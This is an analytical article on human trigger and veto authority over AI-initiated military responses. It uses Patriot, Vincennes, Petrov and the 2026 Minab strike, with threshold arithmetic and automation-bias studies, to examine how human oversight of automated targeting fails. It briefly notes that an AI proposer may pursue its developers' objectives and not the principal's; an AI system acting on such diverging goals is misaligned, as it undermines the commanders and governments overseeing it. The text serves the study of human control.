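# Human Veto and Trigger Authority over AI-Initiated Military Responses

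## What trigger authority and veto authority are

Trigger authority and veto authority are two forms of human control over a military response that software has prepared. Under trigger authority, the response happens only if a person starts it, while under veto authority it goes ahead unless a person stops it. Air-defence crews have worked under both arrangements for decades, but the subject has become more pressing as armed forces connect artificial intelligence (AI) to sensors, targeting software and weapons. Governments often answer worries about such systems by pointing to the person who approves or can stop each response. Whether that person reliably does what their superiors intended depends first on which of the two powers they have.

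### One engagement in five steps

Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can give its operators either trigger authority or veto authority. The Army first fielded it in 1984, and its software is not AI in today's sense, but its engagements follow the same steps that a newer system would have to cover.

The first step is to detect an object by radar. The second is to assess it by identifying its type (an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or a missile that homes on radars) and whether it is hostile. The third is to propose which targets to engage. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the software determines which tracks are hostile and threatening, ranks them in order of engagement, and shows the operators the list. Fourth, a person or a machine must authorise the shot. The last step is to execute it. A launcher fires and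 the missile steers towards its target, though the operator can still abort it in flight (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army over some 35 years, describes two settings for the fourth step. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. The crew and equipment are the same in both modes. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) show a tactical control officer who identifies tracks and decides on engagements, an assistant who fires, and a panel with both the engage button and the override in front of the operator. If the officer doubts a red symbol, which marks a hostile track, and does nothing, the officer has refused the shot in semi-automatic mode but allowed it in automatic mode.

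The two kinds of authority differ only in their default, which is what happens if the person does nothing or cannot be reached. The default takes effect whether the person has decided not to act or is hesitating, busy with another track, wounded, or cut off by a jammed radio link. In the 2012 version of its directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not select new targets by itself if communications failed.

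The default also determines which mistake a person can make by staying silent. Under trigger authority, the mistake is leaving a real attack unanswered, while under veto authority it is letting the system fire at something that was not attacking.

### What "in the loop" leaves open

Public debate mostly uses another vocabulary, in which a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Pentagon has categories of its own in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the first two phrases to them roughly. Adding the default gives this picture:

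| Phrase | Nearest Pentagon category | If the human does nothing | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | No engagement | Trigger |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Engagement goes ahead | Veto |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without a supervising operator | Engagement goes ahead | None after activation |

The second and third rows are closer to each other than the phrases suggest. In the directive's wording, which DefenseScoop (2023) quotes, an autonomous weapon is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and that class expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. A weapon under a human veto is therefore an autonomous weapon in Pentagon terms, even with an alert crew watching it. (The 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed,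 but it defines an operator as a person.)

The phrases also don't specify which step the human takes part in. An older U.S. Army manual lists separate Patriot settings for identification (automatic or manual) and engagement (automatic or semi-automatic). A crew could therefore press the button for every shot while software alone decided what each object was. Describing that crew as "in the loop" would be fair, but it would leave out the most important fact, which is that the crew had no part in identification.

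The phrases describe how a weapon is operated rather than the weapon itself. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive explained in 2023, as Just Security recounts, that the operator makes the final call to engage or abort, which puts the human in the loop. The hardware could support either arrangement, so the choice is a matter of policy. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which arrangement is in use. The maker of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, insists that a human operator performs its precision strikes. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously in Libya, because it reportedly engaged retreating forces with no data link to an operator.

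Elise Annett and James Giordano, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, add the phrase "near the loop" for systems that work within their own niche and bring people in or on the loop as circumstances dictate. They complain that no clear standard exists for how much involvement is enough. The default at least gives an answer that anyone can check by seeing whether the weapon fires when the human does nothing.

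Responses also differ in how they begin. In an AI-recommended response, a commander starts with a problem, software suggests courses of action, and none goes ahead until the commander adopts it. The US company Scale AI calls the use of software agents for this "agentic warfare", and Just Security finds no clear place for such agents in the Pentagon's categories. In an AI-initiated response, the software starts the process. It detects and assesses something, then presents a particular response to a person who has trigger or veto authority over it. An automatic response runs from detection to execution without any chance for a person to intervene. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area for something to strike), reportedly works this way. Patriot's automatic mode is not automatic in this sense, because the operator can still stop it.

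### Permission, means and influence

A person may have the legal authority to start or stop a response without the physical ability to do so, or the ability without the authority. After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the units, denied them any authority to engage, even in self-defence. The crews still had an engage button, but they were no longer permitted to press it without a specific order.

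In the opposite case, a commander has full permission but no time to intervene. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that if a system acts by default and finishes before a human can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority, although the commander will answer for the consequences. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing on 16 September 2026 had a similar worry about targeting.

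Real influence on the result is separate from both permission and a working switch, and neither guarantees it. For roughly 20 years, air-defence systems such as Patriot operated under a requirement of "positive human control" that, in Hawley's experience, nobody had clearly defined. Officials would declare the requirement met with little more than a "warm body" at the console. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

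A person can also lose influence before being asked to decide. Annett and Giordano hold that a final approval or veto comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that narrow the human's choices. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* adds that whoever or whatever controls the number and variety of options displayed can steer the choice unnoticed, and that a person who sees only the machine's inputs may be overseeing nothing. Both are opinion essays, and neither measures how often this happens. They do identify a difference that the default does not capture, since two officers with identical buttons may know completely different things.

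### Three hard cases

Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The commander who approved the attack had trigger authority over it, because no drone would have flown without that approval. But if the drones now hunt for single tanks, each shot goes ahead unless somebody stops it, and the commander can veto those shots only with a working link and enough time. Approving a batch of attacks can therefore give a commander trigger authority over the batch but no authority over the individual attacks in it. The Pentagon counts an attack on a "specific target group" that an operator has selected as semi-autonomous, but it has not made clear how tightly bounded such a group must be. The same problem arose in Operation Spiderweb,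 Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could still identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision if they lost the signal.

A person may arm a weapon hours before it fires. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, finds and destroys enemy radars after a crew launches it. The crew has trigger authority over the launch but not over the choice of a radar it never saw. It approved only a rule to attack whatever transmits in the area. Early arming is therefore similar to rules of engagement and has the same weakness, which is that the facts may change after the person decides.

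A commander can exercise trigger authority without knowing it by arming a weapon that is set to fire automatically. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado in 2003, commanders had the launchers put on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until they had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", which by Hawley's account meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F-18 instead.

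The same shot is also an example of a person being able to abort only after launch. This is veto authority, since the missile flies on if nobody acts, but it lasts only as long as the flight and cannot undo the launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for failing to terminate the engagement in flight, because it judged that enough evidence was available. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and relied on hindsight; he doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18. His objection seems right, since a veto is a poor basis for blame when a person has only seconds to use it and the system still shows the track as a missile. In semi-automatic mode, one operator has trigger authority before launch and veto authority after it.

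### Whose intention counts

A person with trigger or veto authority exercises it for a principal, another person or body whose intention defines the right outcome. The holder is the person who has that authority at the moment of decision. The proposer is the person or system that presents the response to the holder. In a Patriot battery, the proposer is the engagement software, the holder is usually the officer at the console, and the principal is the command that sets the terms for firing, acting for its government.

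A false response is a response to an attack that is not real, or a response the principal would not have wanted. A missed response is a failure to respond when the principal wanted a response. The human and machine together can be said to behave as intended when they make few of either error, weighted by how serious the principal considers each.

Both halves of that definition are necessary. Hawley counts two fratricides, meaning attacks on one's own side, among 11 ballistic-missile engagements in the 2003 war. These were false responses, and the Air Force's remedy stopped them. But it also made Patriot crews wait for a specific authorisation that would often have arrived too late against a ballistic missile. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, and no missed responses occurred because, by luck, no more missiles came. Counting only false responses would make the remedy look like a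 complete success, because it would leave out the risk of missed ones.

The weighing differs from one mission to another. Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. A principal facing the first salvo of a nuclear war will put up with a great many wasted interceptors to avoid one missed warhead. Over Iraq the sky was full of friendly aircraft, and the principal's weights were nothing like that. Logic that suited the first principal could betray the second without any fault in the code. (How sure a holder should be before firing is a matter of arithmetic, and depends on how rare real attacks are.)

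The discussion so far assumes that the holder wants what the principal wants, but several parties have a stake in the decision. The operator may fear a reprimand, the commander may care most about protecting the unit, and the political leader about avoiding a wider war. An ally may lose an aircraft to a false response, as Britain did in 2003. Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. If the proposer is an AI system, it works towards whatever its developers built or trained it to achieve, which may not match what the principal meant.

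### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without public disclosure, a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the process the US armed forces use to decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and described it in a June report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions", and envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and leaves commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of what their forces do.

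The word "initiates" is important because the doctrine says that a person starts each action at present, whereas in its future version the software starts the action and a person watches. This most naturally reads as a shift from trigger to veto authority, since a person whose approval every action needed would be doing more than monitoring. But "monitoring" doesn't specify what happens if the person does nothing, and on the quoted wording alone the person might have no means of stopping anything.

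A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine's chapter concerns the future. But the official did not explain which decisions count as critical. "In the loop" is also ambiguous. In the doctrine it refers to a human who initiates an action, while in common use it can refer to one who merely approves it. If software detects and assesses a target and proposes a strike, an officer who then presses the button is in the loop in the common sense but not in the doctrine's.

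## How well a loyal human catches a machine's mistake

Some operators have private motives, but this section covers holders who want exactly what the principal wants. Even they have to decide how sure to be before responding, and they may misread the evidence or answer too late.

### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let F be the loss from a false response and M the loss from a missed one, both as the principal sees them. If the holder responds, the expected loss is (1 − p)F, because responding is a mistake only when the attack is not real. If the holder does nothing, the expected loss is pM. Responding is therefore better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

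p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the response threshold. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 1% if a missed attack is 99 times worse than a false response, and 90% if a false response is nine times worse than a missed attack. M includes only the harm that a response would have prevented, so it is small when the response would come too late or achieve little.

The principal sets F and M, while the holder has to estimate p, and that estimate depends heavily on how rare real attacks are. In an invented example, a system raises 1,000 alarms, of which 10 are real. The holder answers 80% of alarms in time. Among those, the holder correctly calls 90% of the real alarms real, but also calls 10% of the false alarms real.

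Under trigger authority, a false response happens only if the holder answers in time and mistakes a false alarm for a real attack, which gives 990 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 79 false responses. A real attack meets a response only if the holder answers in time and judges correctly, which happens in 7.2 of 10 attacks and leaves 2.8 unanswered. Under veto authority, the system responds unless the holder answers in time and calls the alarm false. The holder stops the response to about 713 of the 990 false alarms and lets 277 through, but also wrongly stops the response to 0.8 of the 10 real attacks.

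| Arrangement | False responses | Missed responses |
|---|---|---|
| No response to any alarm | 0 | 10 |
| Trigger authority | 79 | 2.8 |
| Veto authority | 277 | 0.8 |
| Automatic response to every alarm | 990 | 0 |

With the same skill, a person produces 277 false responses under veto authority, three and a half times as many as under trigger authority. The holder misjudges only 79 of those alarms and never answers the other 198. If the holder answered every alarm in time, the default would no longer matter, and either authority would produce 99 false responses and 1 missed response.

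A holder who is right 90% of the time still approves more mistaken responses than correct ones. Under trigger authority, the holder approves 7.2 real alarms and 79.2 false ones, so an approved alarm has a one in twelve chance of being real. Approving it makes sense only if M is more than 11 times F. If M is smaller than that, the principal would do better to ignore every alarm.

The choice between trigger and veto authority depends on the 200 alarms that nobody answers in time. Two of them are real and 198 are false, so responding to them is worthwhile only if M is more than 99 times F. If M is more than 891 times F, the veto does more harm than good, because one in 892 of the alarms the holder calls false is a real attack. The principal would then prefer the system to respond automatically. These cut-offs hold only for the rates in the example, but any set of rates produces cut-offs of the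 same kind.

### When the human and the machine make the same mistake

The example assumes that the holder can recognise 90% of the machine's false alarms. To do so, the holder must have information that the machine lacked, or interpret the same evidence better. If half of the false alarms instead come from a fault that looks exactly like an attack when shown on the holder's screen, the holder will approve every one of those that he or she answers. False responses then rise from 79 to about 436 under trigger authority, and from 277 to about 634 under veto authority. The holder's approval also becomes much weaker evidence of an attack, since an approved alarm now has a 1.6% chance of being real, only slightly higher than the 1% chance for an unreviewed alarm.

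In the extreme case, the human sees only the machine's own evidence and always agrees with it. Trigger authority then produces 792 false responses, and veto authority produces all 990. The number is lower under trigger authority only because the human fails to answer a fifth of the alarms, including two real ones.

When the data are sound but the software misreads them, a human looking at the same data may catch the mistake. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point to research on adversarial machine learning that has uncovered software errors human perception would easily avoid. A person with veto or trigger authority who sees the original image might catch such an error, but one who sees only a red symbol can't. If the data themselves are wrong, for example because a record is out of date or an enemy has planted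 a decoy, looking harder at them won't help, and the human needs an independent source to catch the mistake.

Several sources may not be independent, and observers who influence one another provide less evidence than the same number who don't. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a US Army Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He does not explain why all the reports agreed, but a likely reason is that everyone on the ridge expected the enemy and knew what the others had reported.

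An independent check can also miss errors because it tests for the wrong thing. The magazines +972 and Local Call reported in 2023 and 2024 that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked for bombing in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the target was male. According to the reports, as Amoroso and colleagues recount, the system erred in about 10% of cases. Confirming that a target is male would not reveal that the system had wrongly linked him to a militant group. The reports rely on anonymous sources and are disputed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the claim that operators had only seconds is probably incorrect, and attributes the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted.

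### What experiments have measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite is unwarranted distrust, which researchers often call algorithm aversion, in which a person rejects output that the machine's record gave good reason to accept. In the 1,000-alarm example, automation bias would raise the share of false alarms that the holder calls real above 10%, while distrust would lower the share of real alarms that the holder recognises below 90%.

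The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did much of the early work on this question in the 1990s. In an experiment they published with Mark Burdick in 1999, participants performed a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and others had only the instruments. The participants without the computer did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

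Reliability may make this worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more such errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore give the least scrutiny to the mistakes of a warning system that almost never fails.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents used features such as wing shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most of the test rounds,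 an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and respondents could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomised whether its advice was correct.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they could. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted probability of switching was 20% for those with the least background in AI (knowledge, familiarity and experience), 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time with an AI adviser, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

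Switching does not always indicate automation bias, because the advice was sometimes right. Respondents also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing between two options would have produced 2.5. Most of them had little judgement of their own to give up, so the survey is better evidence of who takes advice than of how often a competent operator abandons a correct view.

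Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or under. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and the civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592).

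Those percentages understate how often bad advice works, because the totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians when they count only the rounds with wrong advice and adjust for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Even these rates include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so had no correct answer to abandon. If respondents were right at first about as often as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), roughly one in nine cadets who had been right gave up their answer after wrong advice, as did about one in three such civilians. This is a rough calculation, since the easier test rounds differed from the practice.

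The study's figures for distrust are much harder to use. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that both groups distrust AI more often than they over-trust it. But only about half of the trials had correct advice, so a 44.4% rate across all trials would mean cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Cadets who got 77% of practice rounds right can't have needed correcting that often. The figure probably counts trials as rejections when the participant was already right and had no reason to switch.

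A sounder result is that cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whether it was an AI or a human. This suggests they paid attention to the adviser's stated quality, but it doesn't establish that West Point's training was the cause. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course credit, took the test three years after the civilians, and were much better at it from the start.

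Neither experiment provides the numbers a commander would need for an air-defence crew. The participants were not trained operators, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Neither experiment could measure errors of omission or how often people fail to answer, although unanswered alarms cause most of the false responses under veto authority in the 1,000-alarm example.

### Vincennes, Patriot and Petrov

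Real incidents have stakes that experiments lack, but they are few. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the Airbus since takeoff from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members instead reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

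The captain had trigger authority and decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. The crew had a schedule of civilian flights but failed to find this one in it. They sent several radio warnings, which the aircraft did not answer.

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion because, in their account, Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. This goes somewhat further than the Navy's findings. Aegis had the correct altitude and code, but the crew had to work out from them what the aircraft was. The investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, which is different from distrust of the machine. On either account, the crew introduced a mistake that was not in the sensor data.

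Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidental Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which killed three airmen, partly to failures in automated tracking and in identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. On 23 March the software misclassified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query. In the British Ministry of Defence's account, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and launched in self-defence, which suggests that they had trigger authority. They had little other evidence, because the battery was operating on its own and its communications equipment had not yet arrived.

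Ten days later, a battery in automatic mode, which fires unless a human vetoes it, fired at a false missile track and shot down an F-18. Trigger authority and veto authority had therefore both failed within two weeks, and in both cases nothing on the operators' screens showed that the machine was wrong.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, followed by four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, a decision he said in a 1999 *Washington Post* interview had taken him about five minutes. Ground radars had not confirmed an attack, but missiles launched from the United States would still have been below their horizon. Petrov relied mainly on background knowledge. He thought that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five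 missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket launches.

Petrov had neither trigger nor veto authority over any weapon. His job was to assess the warning and report it, and Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch, so the default was no launch. Nobody can know what they would have done if he had reported the warning as real. He told the BBC in 2013 that the odds of the alarm being real had been about even. At p = 50%, the threshold formula favours holding back whenever responding to a false alarm is worse than failing to respond to a real attack. His decision could therefore have been right even if he had no idea whether the alarm was false.

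Petrov's one success is very weak evidence that a human will reliably catch a machine's mistake, though people often cite it as proof. A person who recognises only half of all false alarms would get a single one right half the time. It would take 29 successes in a row to rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a success rate below 90%. The case also provides no information about how often a person would dismiss a real attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have made the same correct report that night, and would also have dismissed a real attack. Petrov's own reasoning would have led him to reject a real attack that began with five missiles.

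### The approval of the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Commanders had trigger authority over the strike, which was planned in advance and involved no alarm. The same arithmetic still applies if p is the probability that the site was still the military facility listed in the record.

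The Pentagon has not published its findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who expected the Pentagon to withhold its report until after the November 2026 elections at the earliest. Most public information about the approval comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the inquiry said the record still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown changes for almost a decade. They said staff fed the record into Maven, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in past conflicts, but much of that work now took several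 minutes. The officials could not explain why some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site, after cuts that had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one.

CNN's sources described the approval differently, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. They claimed that the targeting systems did carry warnings that some records were outdated, and that senior commanders approved some of the flagged targets anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" and said it contributed directly to the school strike.

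These accounts imply different failures. Staff who assumed that the software would catch old data showed something close to automation bias, or at least made an error of omission. Commanders who saw a warning and went ahead were not misled by the software. Both failures could have happened at different stages, and probably only the full report can settle how much each mattered.

In both accounts, evidence that could have corrected the record did not reach the people who needed it. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Everyone who worked from that database shared its mistake, so more reviewers of the same record would not have helped much. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. A strike on a listed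 building can usually wait for another check, which makes M small and the threshold high. However, the planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and may have thought waiting would do much more harm.

### Whether review makes fast decisions worse

Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that a last-moment human override is least reliable when stakes and speed are highest, because the operator has no more information than the system, processes it more slowly, and is under stress. In his example, soldiers with intelligence linking a threat to a white van see one and must judge it by how it moves, when it appears and whether it behaves unusually. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, he argues, the person is relying on intuition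 under stress.

One objection is that war produces situations for which no model has enough data. Santoro replies that an exhausted operator with seconds to decide is unlikely to handle them better. He wants doctrine and rules of engagement to set in advance how to balance missed threats against wrongful attacks. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong rather than second-guess individual decisions.

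The threshold formula supports part of this argument. F and M reflect the principal's priorities, so letting each operator choose new values during an engagement would gain little. But p changes with every alarm, and an operator may know something relevant to it. Engineers could in principle build such a cue into a model, but they may not have done so in the operator's system.

Sometimes the machine performs better than the human. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 catapult launches from aircraft carriers. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick during launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's flight manual tells them to try to stay "out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely. The example is convincing for catapult launches,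 which are much the same each time and involve no enemy trying to deceive the computer, but it is weaker evidence about identifying targets.

Ramos bases his reply on that difference. He argues that ground combat is chaotic and full of deception, and that a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers, he says, infer intent from context, while software compares patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter. He also thinks AI might have helped him in 2009 by pointing out contradictions between his sources, but he wants a person to make the decision. His case doesn't prove that a person decides better, since he had experienced soldiers and several sources and still gave the wrong order. Neither he nor Santoro offers error rates for people and machines facing the same decisions.

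Amoroso and colleagues argue that checking a warning also takes time. A nuclear missile typically reaches its target in less than 30 minutes. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders more of that time to think. But even a very accurate system may occasionally raise a false alarm, and a single one could start a nuclear war, so people would have to verify every warning. Verification could use up all the time the AI had saved, especially if the system's reasoning is hard to understand.

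The effect of this delay depends on what the system does when the holder doesn't answer in time. Suppose the holder in the 1,000-alarm example checks much more carefully, and judges 99% of alarms correctly but answers only half of them in time. Under trigger authority, false responses fall from 79 to about 5, while missed responses rise from 2.8 to about 5. Under veto authority, the same extra care raises false responses from 277 to 500, because the system goes ahead with every alarm that the holder is still checking when time runs out.

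## When the human or the machine wants something different

The holder in the 1,000-alarm example weighed the two mistakes exactly as the principal did, so every error came from poor evidence, misjudgement or lack of time. Real holders also care about their own lives, careers and comrades. The software that proposes responses may tend to recommend more or less force than the principal would choose. Either difference can produce responses the principal does not want, even when everyone reads the evidence correctly.

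### One alarm, two thresholds

Suppose a government considers a false response nine times as bad as a missed attack, perhaps because most aircraft near a base are airliners. With F at 9 and M at 1, its response threshold is 0.9. The operator has more to fear from a missed attack, which could kill the operator or lead to an inquiry into why nobody fired, than from a false response, which would mostly harm strangers. If the operator's F is 1 and M is 4, the operator's threshold is 0.2.

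The operator and the principal agree about any alarm below 0.2 or above 0.9. Every alarm in between gets a response that the principal does not want. At p = 0.5, the operator expects to lose 0.5 by responding and 2 by holding back, while the principal expects to lose 4.5 if the operator responds and 0.5 if the operator holds back. Over 100 such alarms, an operator who always responds raises the principal's expected loss from 50 to 450, even if the operator reads every alarm correctly. Changing the default makes no difference, because an operator who wants the response will trigger it under trigger authority and let it proceed under veto authority.

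The principal could try to correct this by punishing false responses. A penalty of 35 raises the operator's F from 1 to 36, and 36 / (36 + 4) is 0.9.

| Decision-maker | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal who fears false responses | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Operator who fears a missed attack | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| The same operator with a penalty of 35 | 36 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Principal who fears missed attacks | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
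| Operator who fears blame for firing | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

Such a penalty is hard to impose. The operator's total loss from a false response would have to be nine times the loss from a missed attack, which already includes the risk of being killed, and few lawful punishments are that severe. If inquiries identify and punish only half of all false responses, the penalty must double to 70. It would also fall on careful operators, since someone who fires only at p = 0.95 is still wrong once in 20 shots. Many good operators would avoid the job, and those who stayed would have a strong reason to hide evidence.

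The penalty could be much smaller if it punished the decision rather than the outcome. At p = 0.9 the operator gains 3.5 by firing (0.9 × 4, less 0.1 × 1), so a certain penalty of 3.5 for firing on weaker evidence would be enough. But an inquiry would then have to reconstruct how likely the attack looked at the time. The Army board and Hawley disagreed about that for the F-18 shot down in 2003, even though they had the records. The principal could instead reduce M, the operator's loss from a missed attack, for example by moving the console to a safer place. In this example M would have to fall from 4 to about 0.11, so a little more armour would not be enough.

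An operator may instead fear blame for firing. A principal who expects ballistic missiles may have F at 1 and M at 9, and so want a response to anything above 0.1. An operator who has just seen a colleague punished for hitting a friendly aircraft may have F at 4 and M at 1, and wait for 0.8. For alarms between those values, the operator doesn't fire under trigger authority and stops the response under veto authority. A penalty for false responses would make this operator even more reluctant, so a principal who doesn't know whether an operator is too ready or too reluctant to respond can't know which penalty to set.

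### Where the differences come from

Fear of death is the simplest reason an operator might want something different from what their government wants. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado thought a missile was heading for them. A government in London or Washington could give the lives of the Tornado's crew and the Patriot crew equal weight, but few people inside the battery could.

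Concern for their careers can also push officers toward firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship had not fired at the aircraft, and the Navy reprimanded the captain, whose career ended. The Navy disciplined nobody after the Vincennes shootdown the following year. A captain who compared the two cases could conclude that holding fire was the greater risk to a career. Two cases don't establish a policy, and nobody can show that the Stark affected the decision aboard the Vincennes, but officers in the Gulf certainly knew about it.

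Unit loyalty can lower even an unselfish operator's threshold. A commander may accept great personal danger but still count the deaths of their own soldiers more heavily than those of foreign civilians or an ally's pilots. Selecting braver or more altruistic people would not remove this difference, and might increase it.

An operator may also fear blame for overruling a machine. An operator might normally have F and M both at 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. If the system recommends firing, an operator who wrongly refuses will have to explain ignoring a correct warning, which might raise M to 3. An operator who wrongly fires can point to the recommendation, which might cut F to 0.5. The threshold then drops to about 0.14. If the system recommends holding fire, the same reasoning puts F at 3 and M at 0.5, and the threshold rises to about 0.86. These numbers are invented, but they show how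 fear of blame can look like automation bias to an observer. Training operators to spot the machine's mistakes won't change this behavior, since the operator may have already spotted the mistake.

Political leaders direct the armed forces on behalf of citizens, but they also want to stay in office. A leader who expects humiliation in a crisis to end his or her career has little more to lose if a reckless response fails, and much to gain if it succeeds. Political scientists call taking this risk gambling for resurrection. Another leader may have the opposite incentive, for example if an election is close and voters oppose a war.

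### The Pentagon's counter-drone memo

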